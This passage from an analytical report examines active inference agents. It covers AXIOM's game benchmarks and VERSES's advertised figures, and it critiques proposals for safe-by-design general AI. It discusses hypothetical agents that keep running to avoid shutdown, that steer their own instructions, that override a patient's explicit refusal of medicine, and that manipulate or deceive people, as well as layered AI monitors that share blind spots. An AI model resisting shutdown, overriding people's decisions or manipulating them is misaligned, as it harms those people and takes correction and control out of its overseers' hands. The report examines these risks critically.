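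LeCun's planner has one advantage over active inference when it comes to shutdown. Its objective doesn't reward uncertain outcomes, so it has no reason to make the off switch unreliable if its cost function rates running and being off equally. It would still have an instrumental reason to keep running whenever shutdown left other terms in that function high. A penalty for disobedience might outweigh that reason, but the designer would have to define obedience so that the agent couldn't satisfy it by influencing what it is told to do.

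In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares future AI systems to research assistants and says that "we will still be their boss" even if they are smarter. This assumes that the systems will do as they are told. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. Better sandboxes would make any agent safer, including LeCun's, but they restrain it from outside and are no evidence that built-in costs work.

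Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises LeCun as saying that such systems will be safe by construction, much as careful engineering and regulation make airliners safe. Aircraft engineers can test the safety systems they rely on, but the JEPA planners built so far don't include the safety objectives his claim depends on.

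## How well have active inference systems performed?

Most of the agents described so far operate in environments with a handful of states. A maze with five locations is enough to show that an agent reads a cue before it moves, but a general AI has to handle camera images, moving objects and tasks for which nobody has written a model. *From pixels to planning*, a paper by active inference researchers, acknowledges that applications "have been largely limited to small-scale problems".

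The first attempts at larger problems replaced hand-written arrays with neural networks. Fountas and colleagues combined such networks with Monte Carlo tree search in 2020. A 2021 method called Contrastive Active Inference trained agents to tell matching observations from mismatched ones, so they didn't have to reconstruct every pixel. Many of the tasks were still modest, such as the mountain car and balancing pole that Shin and colleagues used the same year.

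*From pixels to planning* returned to the discrete tables of the standard agent and stacked them in levels. Friston and colleagues call the result a renormalising generative model, after a technique in physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026), a guide to rebuilding the method, explains that the method groups local patterns, turns recurring configurations into coarser states, and treats a sequence at one level as a single event at the level above.

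In a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, a block of two by two pixels has 16 possible configurations. If only five occur in the training images, one state with five possible values is enough to describe the block. The model then summarises groups of four blocks in the same way, and after five levels a single state covers the whole image. If each level also joins two successive moments into one event, a step at the top level spans 32 frames, so the agent can plan far ahead in few steps.

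Friston and colleagues used the same kind of model for classification, compression, generation, prediction and planning. An obvious weakness is that the model stores recurring configurations, so it has no entry for one that has never occurred. If a ball turns up somewhere new, the upper levels may have no state for it, although a child would see the same ball in a different place. The next system from the same circle of researchers addressed this with a built-in assumption that the world contains objects.

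### How AXIOM learns a game

Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), working mostly at VERSES, built AXIOM, an agent that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen without neural networks. AXIOM starts with the assumption that a scene consists of objects that mostly follow smooth paths and affect each other only occasionally, for instance when they collide. It learns the rest while playing, one frame at a time, by lowering variational free energy.

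AXIOM's world model consists of four mixture models. A mixture model explains each piece of data as coming from one of several components, each with its own typical values. In the game Impact, a version of Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The four models have the following roles in this game.

The first model finds the objects by assigning each pixel, based on its colour and position, to one of up to 32 slots. Each slot represents a patch of a certain colour, place and size, so one would come to represent the ball and another the paddle. The second model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one brick applies to other bricks. The third holds up to 500 simple motions, such as falling or sliding, which all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule that gives an object's next state from its present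 one. The fourth model uses an object's position, speed and type, the nearest other object, and the agent's action to predict which motion the object will follow next and whether the agent will gain or lose a point.

AXIOM creates a new component for an event when the best existing component's fit to it falls below a threshold. The first time the ball gets past the paddle and the agent loses a point, the fourth model may therefore store the event with its exact location, and a miss elsewhere gets a second component. Every 500 frames, the agent examines up to 2,000 pairs of these components and merges a pair if the merged version predicts rewards and motions at least as well. In this game, merging turns the separate misses into a general rule that the agent loses a point wherever along the bottom the ball gets through.

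To plan, AXIOM samples 512 sequences of 32 actions, runs each one through its model three times, and scores it by

score = Σ<sub>τ</sub> γ<sup>τ</sup> (r<sub>τ</sub> + λ IG<sub>τ</sub>)

where r<sub>τ</sub> is the predicted reward at step τ and IG<sub>τ</sub> is the expected information gain about the fourth model's parameters, the term that the standard agent calls novelty. The discount γ, just below 1, makes later steps count slightly less. Like LeWorldModel, AXIOM plans again after every action, and it uses the best tenth of the sequences to guide its next round of sampling. (As printed, the paper's formula for G penalises information gain, but its planning algorithm adds it to the reward, which fits how the agent behaves.)

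This score matters for the earlier argument about rewards and priors. AXIOM's preferences are just the points that the game awards, and the score includes an explicit weight on curiosity, λ, which Heins and colleagues set to 0.1. Sajid and colleagues had said that an active inference agent could do without this kind of parameter.

### The Gameworld results

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games inspired by arcade classics such as Pong and Breakout. They generated the games with the help of a large language model. An agent gets one point for each success, loses one for each failure, and has 10,000 steps to learn and play. They compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning agents known for learning from little data. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") learns which actions earn reward without a model of the world, while DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, learns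 a world model first. The table gives the total reward over the 10,000 steps, as the mean and standard deviation of ten runs. The last two columns show AXIOM with its information gain or its merging switched off.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No information gain | No merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 | −87 ± 12 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 | 8 ± 3 |
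| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 | −34 ± 25 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 | −67 ± 3 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 | 165 ± 14 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 | 141 ± 19 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 | 45 ± 15 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 | 48 ± 13 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 | 197 ± 21 |
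| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 | −45 ± 5 |

AXIOM beat both rivals on six games and tied with the better one on Aviate and Jump. It came last on Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes AXIOM's average as higher or on par in every game. Its leads were large on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but those on Bounce and Impact were small compared with the variation between runs. The rivals had barely begun to learn Gold and Hunt.

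Heins and colleagues also ran BBF and DreamerV3 for 100,000 steps on Gold and Hunt, ten times as many as AXIOM had. On Hunt, BBF reached about the same score as AXIOM, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. On Gold, both learned but levelled off below AXIOM. DreamerV3's failure on Hunt is odd, given its record and the simplicity of the game. Heins and colleagues mostly used its published settings, and tuning it for these games might narrow the gap.

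A more general reservation is that the games suit AXIOM. VERSES wrote in its June 2025 newsletter that it developed Gameworld 10k to demonstrate AXIOM's abilities. Every game has plain, single-coloured objects that move along continuous paths and seldom interact. AXIOM assumes all this before its first step, while BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn it from the pixels within their 10,000 steps. Heins and colleagues say they chose this design to study how agents learn a game's dynamics without the added difficulty of picking objects out of complicated images.

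AXIOM's results are good evidence that suitable built-in assumptions can make learning very fast. In another test, the researchers told AXIOM how close two objects must be to affect each other, using a distance tuned to each game, and its average score rose on nine of the ten games. But AXIOM describes an object as a patch of one colour, which is a poor description of a dog in a photograph, and it can't yet acquire assumptions that suit a different kind of world. The researchers call this inability their main limitation and leave Atari and Minecraft to later work.

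VERSES had originally announced a harder test. Jotup's *VERSES Challenges AI Industry with Benchmark Tests* describes a plan to learn Atari games from 10,000 steps of experience, based on an established benchmark of 26 games. According to The Deep Dive's *Verses AI Genius Platform Outperforms Leading Algorithms In Atari 10K Challenge*, the company then reported its own results for three of the 26 games (Pong, Boxing and Freeway), in which its software Genius outperformed a system called IRIS with 90% less data.

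One of AXIOM's strengths has nothing to do with its score. Halfway through some runs, Heins and colleagues changed the shapes or colours of all the objects. AXIOM coped with new shapes, but new colours often made it treat familiar objects as unknown ones, and its score dropped until it had relearned them. The researchers could see which of the model's numbers stood for colour, so they told the agent to identify objects by shape alone. This prevented the drop in games like Explode, where each type has its own shape. It didn't help in Hunt or Fruits, where things to collect and things to avoid can look alike apart from colour. An engineer could hardly make such a targeted repair to a large neural network. (BBF and DreamerV3 needed it less, since BBF was unaffected by either change and DreamerV3 by new shapes.)

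### Does the curiosity term help?

Friston, then chief scientist at VERSES, wrote in the same newsletter that AXIOM chooses actions that improve its learning. He called this "a key advance that is missing from conventional approaches" and credited it with the agent's efficiency. The experiment that removed the information gain term tests that claim directly, and the results are evidence against it. AXIOM's average was higher without the term on eight of the ten games. Its averages for all ten games add up to 712 with the term and 849 without it, compared with 15 for BBF and 21 for DreamerV3.

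Most of these differences are within one standard deviation, so the term probably made little difference on most games. It clearly lowered the score on Drive and Cross. It may have helped noticeably only on Bounce, where the spread between runs is also wide.

In Cross, the player has to cross a road with eight lanes of traffic and loses a point for every collision. A collision is informative to an agent that knows little about cars, so AXIOM sought out several. Without the information term, it stayed at the roadside after the first few collisions and scored −7, the best of any agent in the table. Total reward therefore favours an agent that has stopped trying over one that is still exploring, which makes it a poor measure of the value of curiosity in this game. But AXIOM's pursuit of collisions has the same fault as the gamble in the food example, which earned credit for an informative shock.

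Merging made AXIOM perform worse in Cross. Once it had merged its experiences of moving up the screen into one familiar component, it predicted that it would gain no new information by going further up, but would gain some by hitting another type of car. With merging switched off, each location kept its own component, so the unvisited places near the top attracted the agent. Its average improved from −68 to −34.

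In other games, merging was among the most valuable parts of the design. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt. The player can roam in two dimensions in both games, so an agent that has met a dog in one corner needs to know that dogs are dangerous in the other corners too.

Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in games that are hard to explore. That is plausible, but they designed Gameworld so that success wouldn't depend on difficult exploration, and in Explode information gain influenced the agent for only the first few hundred steps. The benchmark therefore can't show whether agents that minimise expected free energy explore better than agents that use other methods. An agent that planned with AXIOM's world model but scored plans by predicted reward alone, and so was in effect a reward maximiser, did at least as well as the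 full version. This shows that AXIOM's efficiency came mainly from its world model.

### From the paper's numbers to the company's

Most of the figures VERSES used to advertise AXIOM don't appear in the AXIOM paper. The company's white paper on Gameworld compares AXIOM only with DreamerV3.

| Measure | AXIOM | DreamerV3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Steps to competence | 3,175 | 24,207 | 7.6 |
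| GPU hours to competence | 0.16 | 6.23 | 39 |
| Parameters (millions) | 0.95 | 420 | 442 |

The factor of 39 reflects both faster steps and fewer of them. In the paper, 10,000 steps take AXIOM about half an hour and DreamerV3 two and a half hours on the same type of processor, so AXIOM is five times as fast per step. It also needs 7.6 times fewer steps, and multiplying the two gives 38. A company release that Mammoth Times reprinted as *VERSES Digital Brain Featured in WIRED and Popular Mechanics* (2025) says that AXIOM "learned 39× faster". This is right for processor time, but the factor for sample efficiency, the amount of experience needed to learn, is 7.6.

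The release also includes the claim "99% less compute". Cutting 6.23 hours to 0.16 saves 97%. The white paper also gives 97%, and its 99% figure refers to the size of the model. The difference matters because a 99% saving would be a 100-fold reduction, while these times show a reduction of about 39-fold.

Even the factor of 39 may be too high. The paper reports that AXIOM takes 18 milliseconds per step to update its model and 534 to plan when it samples 512 sequences, as it did for the main results. At that rate, 10,000 steps take 92 minutes, three times the half hour given elsewhere in the paper. DreamerV3's times per step add up to 174 minutes for the same number of steps. On these figures, AXIOM is only about twice as fast per step as DreamerV3, and the overall factor falls to about 14.

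The company's comparison leaves out BBF, which also takes about half an hour per game and has 6.5 million parameters, at most about 20 times as many as AXIOM. A customer who looked only at DreamerV3 would conclude that deep reinforcement learning needs far more computation than AXIOM, but BBF doesn't. The better argument for AXIOM is its higher scores on Gold and Hunt.

VERSES says that an independent firm, Soothsayer Analytics, validated the results. VERSES gave the firm its paper, mathematical proofs and source code to review. Soothsayer Analytics (2025) describes an assessment of AXIOM's theoretical foundations, and the firm's lead researcher stated that it had validated the claim of significant gains over leading deep reinforcement learning models. Such a review can catch mistakes in the proofs or code, but it can't show whether the benchmark favours AXIOM, because the reviewers took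 the ten games as given. A more demanding test would have outsiders run AXIOM on games that VERSES didn't design, which is possible because the agent's code and the benchmark are public.

### Rearranging a simulated house

VERSES also has a result in robotics, which is more demanding than games with flat coloured shapes. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) tested a mobile robot with an arm on Habitat, Meta's benchmark of simulated household tasks. They report that their system outperformed the best existing methods on all three long tasks, and that this is the first demonstration of active inference on a modern robotics benchmark of such complexity.

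The robot's controller has two levels, both based on active inference. The upper level chooses among discrete skills, and the lower level moves the robot's whole body to carry out the chosen skill. To put a cup in the sink, for example, the upper level might choose to drive to the table, pick up the cup, drive to the sink and put the cup down. If the cup slips, the robot's observations no longer fit the belief that it is holding the cup, so the upper level can choose to pick it up again. Pezzato and colleagues count this kind of recovery among the method's advantages.

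They also stress that the robot needs no offline training, and VERSES presents the result under the heading "without Pre-training". This helps where training data are scarce or a mistake could break something. But a robot that hasn't learned what a skill does must get this knowledge from its designers, much as AXIOM gets its idea of objects. Comparing it with a system that learned its skills from experience shows that the engineers' models were good, but is weaker evidence of how either system would cope with a task the engineers hadn't thought of.

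Simulation also leaves out much of what makes household work difficult. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) describes an earlier modular system for the Home Assistant Benchmark in Habitat. It lists its simplified model of grasping among its limitations and leaves real robots to future work. A robot that recovers from a failed grasp in simulation may fail in different ways with a real object, such as a wet cup.

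### Mastermind against language models

VERSES compared its system with other AI models at Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code of colours and gets a hint after each guess. Each system played 100 games, with up to ten guesses per game. VERSES's *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* reports that an agent built with Genius solved every game, and was 140 times faster and 5,260 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1-preview. The company repeated the test against DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, and Stockhouse's *Canadian AI beats DeepSeek challenges that you can also play* (2025) relays its figures of 245 times faster and 779 times cheaper.

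| System | Games solved | Time for 100 games | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 100% | just over 5 minutes | $0.05 |
| o1-preview | 71% | 12.5 hours | about $263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 26 hours | $38.94 |

Most of these figures come from Best of AI, a news aggregator that summarized the company's releases. The cost for o1-preview follows from the factor of 5,260.

Mastermind suits active inference unusually well, because finding the code is almost entirely a matter of gathering information. The common version, with four pegs in six colours, has 1,296 possible codes. An agent that considers them equally likely has an uncertainty of ln 1,296 = 7.17 nats. A guess can produce 14 different hints, so one hint provides at most ln 14 = 2.64 nats, and the agent needs at least three to be sure of the code. An agent that picks the guess with the highest expected information gain will rule out wrong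 codes quickly.

But a short program with no theory of intelligence behind it can do the same. It lists the 1,296 possible codes, crosses out those that contradict the hints so far, and guesses one of the remainder. This works because the hints are always accurate, the rules never change, and ten guesses are plenty. The comparison doesn't include a program of this sort as a baseline, so it shows only that software with a model of Mastermind plays it more cheaply than a general language model reasoning in words, as one would expect of specialised software. Best of AI's *VERSES Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 Model in Code-Breaking "Mastermind" Challenge* (2025) notes that VERSES itself describes Genius as a domain-specific model that can extend what language models do. That is a sensible use for Genius, but a more modest claim than outperforming language models at reasoning.

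### Does performance grow with scale?

Much of deep learning's success comes from the fact that larger networks have kept improving when given more data and computation. Nobody has shown a comparable trend for the agents in this section. AXIOM adds components only until its model can account for a game. This keeps it small, but it also means that more data and computation would help little unless the environment were more complex.

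Several papers from 2026 consider larger agents. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) connects active inference with test-time scaling, which means improving a system by letting it compute for longer before each decision. A small piece of evidence from AXIOM isn't encouraging. Heins and colleagues varied the number of action sequences from 64 to 512 and the number of simulations of each from one to five. They found no significant differences in performance, only a slight average improvement with more planning. This is perhaps unsurprising in simple games, where a short search may already find a good move.

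*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) takes an engineering approach. It describes itself as a complement to the 2022 white paper, which set out a path from present-day AI to networks of agents with shared intelligence but deliberately left open how to build each agent. More than three years later, work on that question was still at the proposal stage. The 2026 guide to renormalising models is similarly practical and could help other laboratories reproduce the method, which would be valuable because the AXIOM, Habitat and Mastermind results all come from VERSES.

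Predictive coding, the neural side of the theory, has made some progress. VERSES (2025) describes a method, in a paper accepted at the leading machine learning conference NeurIPS, for training predictive coding networks more than 100 layers deep, with competitive results on standard classification tasks. Such depth was previously out of reach. However, this is a result about learning rather than agents, because a classifier has no preferences and does not plan.

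### ARC-AGI-3 as an outside yardstick

A benchmark that neither VERSES nor its rivals designed would be more informative. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can explore and solve games it has never seen. Human players can solve all of them. A player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is before pursuing it, which is close to what active inference is meant to be good at. In its research summary, VERSES claims that Gameworld 10k has "a direct, strong relevance to solving the ARC-AGI-3 challenge".

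François Chollet, the series' creator, told WIRED that the company's AXIOM work struck him as "very original" and that its general goals matched the problems he considers most important, according to TipRanks' *VERSES announces third party recognition for digital brain*. He was commenting on the direction of the research and hadn't tested the agent.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. A small agent that explored efficiently could have stood out by scoring 10%, but frontier models have since passed that score. The foundation put Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September, using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of a game, Astra scored 99.9%.

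VERSES's summary gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for AXIOM or any other system, and there is no confirmed evidence that any active inference agent has a verified score. Astra had an enormous amount of training before it played the games, while AXIOM starts each game with only its assumptions about objects, so Astra's results don't refute the claim that AXIOM learns more from less data. But they weaken the argument that large neural networks can't explore unfamiliar worlds and that doing so requires a different kind of agent.

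## What have companies and researchers claimed about safe general AI, and what became of the claims?

Between 2022 and 2025, advocates of active inference published four proposals for general AI that would be safe by design: a white paper about networks of agents, an open letter to OpenAI, a roadmap for agents that learn what people prefer, and a design for agents that state their goals in ordinary language. None included an experiment on safety. The company VERSES wrote the letter, and its researchers led the white paper and the roadmap. VERSES stopped its AI research in June 2026.

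### Many agents that share beliefs

In the 2022 white paper, Friston and colleagues expect the most capable AI to be a network of people and machines rather than a single superintelligent machine. The people and machines would each have their own model of the world and exchange beliefs, which the paper calls "shared intelligence".

They illustrate it with an elephant in a dark room. One person feeling their way around eventually works out what is there from the tail, the legs and the trunk. Six people who report to each other work it out much faster, if they share a language and a concept of a trunk. In the proposed network, each message would carry probabilities, labelled with their subject and source. An agent would attend to the messages it expected to learn most from.

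Suppose that what each of the six people feels is three times as likely if there is an elephant in the room as if there isn't. Starting from even odds, one report raises the probability of an elephant to 0.75, and six independent reports raise it to 0.9986. But if five people are only repeating what the first one told them, the probability should stay at 0.75. A network that counted the repetitions as new evidence would wrongly calculate 0.9986. The label identifying a message's source helps only if agents also keep track of what the sender had heard from others.

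The white paper makes three arguments that bear on safety, the most concrete being that people could audit these agents. Their models divide the world into explicit states, so an investigator could query the models, trace an inference after the fact and measure bias. This argument is convincing where the states have clear meanings, as they do in the T-shaped maze that Wilson and colleagues used.

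Another argument is that agents with shared models can take each other's perspective, and that sharing models leads them to share goals. This could help a machine cooperate with people, but it would also spread mistakes. An active inference agent's preferences are part of its model, so if agents copy preferences from each other, a badly written one reaches all of them. In a footnote, Friston and colleagues cite simulations in which agents that preferred certain partners formed echo chambers.

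Friston and colleagues also argue that the network must protect people's individuality, because its intelligence depends on members who know different things. But this reason for valuing a person lasts only while the network can learn from them. Once it can predict what someone will report, it expects to gain almost no information by listening to them. Friston and colleagues also write that maximising model evidence means making the world as predictable as possible. An agent can make a person more predictable by getting to know them, or by leaving them fewer choices. The white paper lists the loss of a healthy diversity of views as an outcome to avoid, but doesn't describe a mechanism that would prevent it.

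The paper cites simulations in which interacting agents come to share a model. These are evidence that such agents can agree, but not that their agreement would be good for anyone. Friston and colleagues are more cautious about bias than the company was in its later publicity. They say that their approach doesn't remove the dangers, that narrowly technical means can't resolve them, and that new policies, regulation and ethical norms will probably be necessary.

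#### A timetable for general intelligence

The January 2024 version of the white paper ends with a timetable of four stages.

| Stage | What the agents do | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Act to gain information and reach preferred outcomes | 6 months |
| Sophisticated | Plan by predicting what they would believe after each action | 1 year |
| Sympathetic | Model the minds of their users and of other agents | 2 years |
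| Shared | Form a collective intelligence with each other and with people | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means responsive to sensory input and doesn't imply consciousness. The paper equates the sophisticated stage with what people usually call artificial general intelligence, and the shared stage roughly with superintelligence.

The definition of the sophisticated stage makes general intelligence sound much closer than it was. The definition matches sophisticated inference, a planning method that Friston and colleagues published in 2020 and that an agent can use in a maze with five locations. The paper lists the stage as established in theory and in proof of principle, with only deployment at scale still provisional. An agent can therefore reach this stage while falling far short of the human-level ability across domains that the paper's introduction calls general intelligence.

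Counting from January 2024, the sophisticated stage was due at the start of 2025 and the sympathetic stage at the start of 2026. By then VERSES had results on simple video games, a simulated house and Mastermind, but no general agent. The shared stage is due in 2032.

### The appeal to OpenAI

On 19 December 2023, VERSES took out a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* addressed to OpenAI's board. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. VERSES said in *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* that it believed it qualified. Wright (2023) reported the letter in the trade press the same day, in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*.

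The letter quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said in November that AGI would need another breakthrough beyond language models. VERSES claimed to have had "a significant internal breakthrough" that made probabilistic AI fast enough to use at scale. The company's statements differed on how far this work had progressed. According to the letter, the new agents were "matching and often surpassing" the best deep learning systems with far less data. In its press release of the same day, VERSES (2023) said only that its agents "may soon be able to match and surpass" them. In a longer explanation published on its website after the letter, VERSES defined the breakthrough as "the development of active inference at scale" and said that much of the work was still in progress and that the preliminary results were promising.

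The charter requires a project that is close to building AGI and likely to get there before OpenAI, and a promising new route falls short of that. The letter itself described the work as early-stage. VERSES was also invoking a clause about AGI, yet the later explanation said that AI research should aim for shared intelligence rather than AGI in the usual sense of one system that can be used anywhere.

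#### Why VERSES said its agents would be safe

On safety, VERSES said in the letter that people would be able to interpret the agents' decisions. It also said that the agents have a "natural drive toward homeostasis" and would seek a balance with others and their environment, forming "healthy, stable ecosystems". VERSES later added that such goals are self-limiting, but this is true only when the designer chooses the targets well.

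Harmony doesn't follow from homeostasis, because an agent can keep itself stable by harming others. A wolf regulates its temperature and blood sugar well, partly by eating deer. Wolves and deer can form a stable ecosystem, but that stability doesn't protect individual deer. The company's own white paper lists equilibria resembling predator-prey systems among those that AI should avoid. To rule them out, a designer would have to include people's welfare in the agent's preferences, as with any other kind of agent.

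VERSES also relied on technical standards. With its nonprofit arm, the Spatial Web Foundation, it had developed a common language for describing the world and given it to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets standards. VERSES compared such standards to those for power outlets, which let people plug in a phone anywhere without starting a fire. Common formats would make it easier to identify agents and inspect what they send each other. But an outlet standard doesn't control what the appliance does, and an agent with a harmful goal could still send correctly formatted messages.

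#### What followed

VERSES promised validation tests "in the coming months" in its press release, and results over the next year in its later explanation. It published results, most substantially in the 2025 AXIOM paper. They measured scores, speed and cost, but not whether an agent accepted correction, stayed within limits or lived in harmony with others. The AXIOM paper couldn't have tested the claim about homeostasis, because its agent's goal was to collect as many points as possible. OpenAI continued to build its own large models.

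VERSES had a reasonable case for asking others to examine an alternative to deep learning. The independent evaluation its letter also requested would have been useful whatever the result. But the letter asked for help under a clause meant for a project close to building general AI, and it offered no public evidence that VERSES was close.

### Agents that learn what people prefer

The third proposal, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), is more careful and more technical. It starts from the fact that an active inference agent's model contains its preferences. If people can be described in the same way, a machine that learned a person's model would also learn that person's preferences and could then act to fulfil them.

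This requires structure learning, which means working out which hidden variables exist and how they affect each other, as well as estimating the numbers in a model someone else designed. Da Costa and colleagues call an agent "empathetic" if it has beliefs about the mental states of others. Its curiosity would then extend to people, so an assistant given a vague request might ask clarifying questions before acting. The agent would also be uncertain about people's wishes, which is what made the robot in the off-switch game defer.

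Learning preferences from behaviour is difficult, though, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Someone who walks past an open door may like it open, or may want it shut and not have noticed. Both explanations predict the same action, so the robot can't tell from the action alone which is right. Da Costa and colleagues point out that researchers in computational psychiatry already infer models from patients' choices, by selecting whichever model best explains those choices. That is encouraging, but a household robot would have to do it without a controlled task or a short list of candidate models.

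#### Measuring harm in nats

Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the evidence for that person's model, ln P(*d*), where *d* is what the person has experienced. They define harm as the negative of this, which is the person's surprise. They count a machine as aligned with someone if its behaviour is probable under that person's model.

Suppose someone with a chronic illness expects to be in pain on 90% of days. A day with pain has a surprise of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats, and a day without pain has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats. If P is the person's forecast, the definition counts the pain-free day as the harmful one. Da Costa and colleagues would reply that the model describes how things should ideally be from the person's point of view. This avoids the absurd result, but it makes P a preference distribution. The definition then works only if the machine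 can already distinguish what the person wants from what they expect, which is the problem Byrnes raised.

Da Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that this definition counts a rock at rest as aligned with people, because the rock behaves just as they expect, even though it does nothing to help them.

#### A mathematical First Law

To make the idea more specific, Da Costa and colleagues sketch the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, as an illustration and not as a practical solution. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

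Their version of the First Law is an agent whose only preference concerns a person's level of harm. It minimises risk plus ambiguity as usual. One of their suggestions for P* is a distribution that falls exponentially as harm increases, so zero harm is the most preferred level and each further nat of harm is less preferred than the last.

This has the same flaw as the 70/30 lottery. Suppose harm can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 nats, the robot can observe it directly, and P* is proportional to e<sup>−harm</sup>. The preferred probabilities are then 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

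| What the robot predicts | Average harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No harm, for certain | 0 | 0.440 |
| The same spread of harm as P* | 0.507 | 0 |

The robot would prefer the second policy, which harms the person 36% of the time, to one that never harms them. If the exponential falls five times as steeply, the preferred policy causes harm in only 0.7% of cases, and its advantage shrinks to 0.007 nats. A robot that always took the lowest score would still choose it, though an ordinary agent that minimised expected harm would not. The risk term therefore makes the robot accept some harm in this example, although Da Costa and colleagues are right that it also promotes caution by making the agent avoid outcomes that are improbable under P*.

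#### When the robot knows best

Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to learn Asimov's Second and Third Laws without having them programmed in. They reason that disobeying people harms them, so a robot that minimises harm would learn to obey. It would also learn to protect itself, because it can't help anyone if it no longer exists.

The robot's obedience is then only as reliable as its estimate of the harm. For example, a patient might refuse a medicine. The robot predicts 3 nats of harm from the illness if it respects the refusal and 2 nats of distress if it gives the medicine anyway, so it gives the medicine. If it has overestimated the harm from the illness by more than 1 nat, it has overridden the patient's refusal and made them worse off.

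Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would do what makes people better off even if those people "explicitly order otherwise". They conclude that its ability to intervene should stay limited until it understands what benefits humans better than humans do. Until then, safety would depend on outside limits rather than on the agent's objective. Someone would also have to decide when the agent's understanding was good enough, and the agent's own confidence would be a poor guide.

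They also acknowledge that an empathetic machine can use its understanding of people to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good. If the robot serves several people, its designer has to decide how to combine their preferences. They call this a complex ethical and societal question outside the paper's scope.

They also mention a route to alignment that needs no model of other minds. Gut bacteria are mostly aligned with their hosts, presumably without understanding them. In a "free-energy equilibrium", a group's interactions would maximise the well-being of each member. The concept generalises the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which nobody can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Simulated populations may reach such equilibria naturally, though possibly only over evolutionary time. But a Nash equilibrium can leave everyone worse off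 than cooperation would, so stability alone doesn't show that a group is safe.

The paper reports no tests of these ideas. An implementation would need agents that can represent other agents with different models, a capability that "remains to be developed". A later version of the roadmap cites AXIOM as evidence that its components are practical. AXIOM learns structure, but the objects in its games have no beliefs or wishes, so its success supports the roadmap's ideas about learning how a world works more than those about learning what people want.

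### Beliefs and goals in ordinary language

Wen begins the August 2025 framework for safer AGI by criticising existing active inference agents. Wen writes that in complex environments, preferences stored as arrays of numbers are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network. This contradicts what VERSES told OpenAI about transparency.

Wen proposes having a large language model write the arrays as sentences. The paper's running example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The A array would become a set of statements, for example that a diagonally symmetrical pattern should show matching elements on both sides of the diagonal. The B array would become statements about what each operation does, for example that rotating a pattern leaves its structure intact. The agent's preferences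 might include finding a simple solution that fits every example, and they remain separate from its beliefs, as in the standard planning agent.

Many such agents would form a hierarchy with people at the top. Each level would pass preferences down and report unexpected results up. Wen claims this gives "compositional safety guarantees", because a lower agent's errors can't spread without approval from above, several agents can check critical decisions, and every agent inherits its goals from the level above.

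These precautions are sensible, but they guarantee less than the phrase suggests. Approval from a higher agent helps only if that agent notices the error. If each of three agents misses a dangerous plan 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. But three agents built on the same language model probably share many blind spots, and if these coincide completely, all three miss the plan 10% of the time.

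Wen also proposes checking the agent's reasoning by having the language model interpret the situation using each of the two formulas for free energy, and keep revising until the interpretations agree. This could catch careless reasoning but not a wrong model of the world, because the two formulas are equal whatever the model contains. In the corridor example, they would agree even if the designer had entered the wrong figures for the draught sensor.

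#### Do the sentences control the behaviour?

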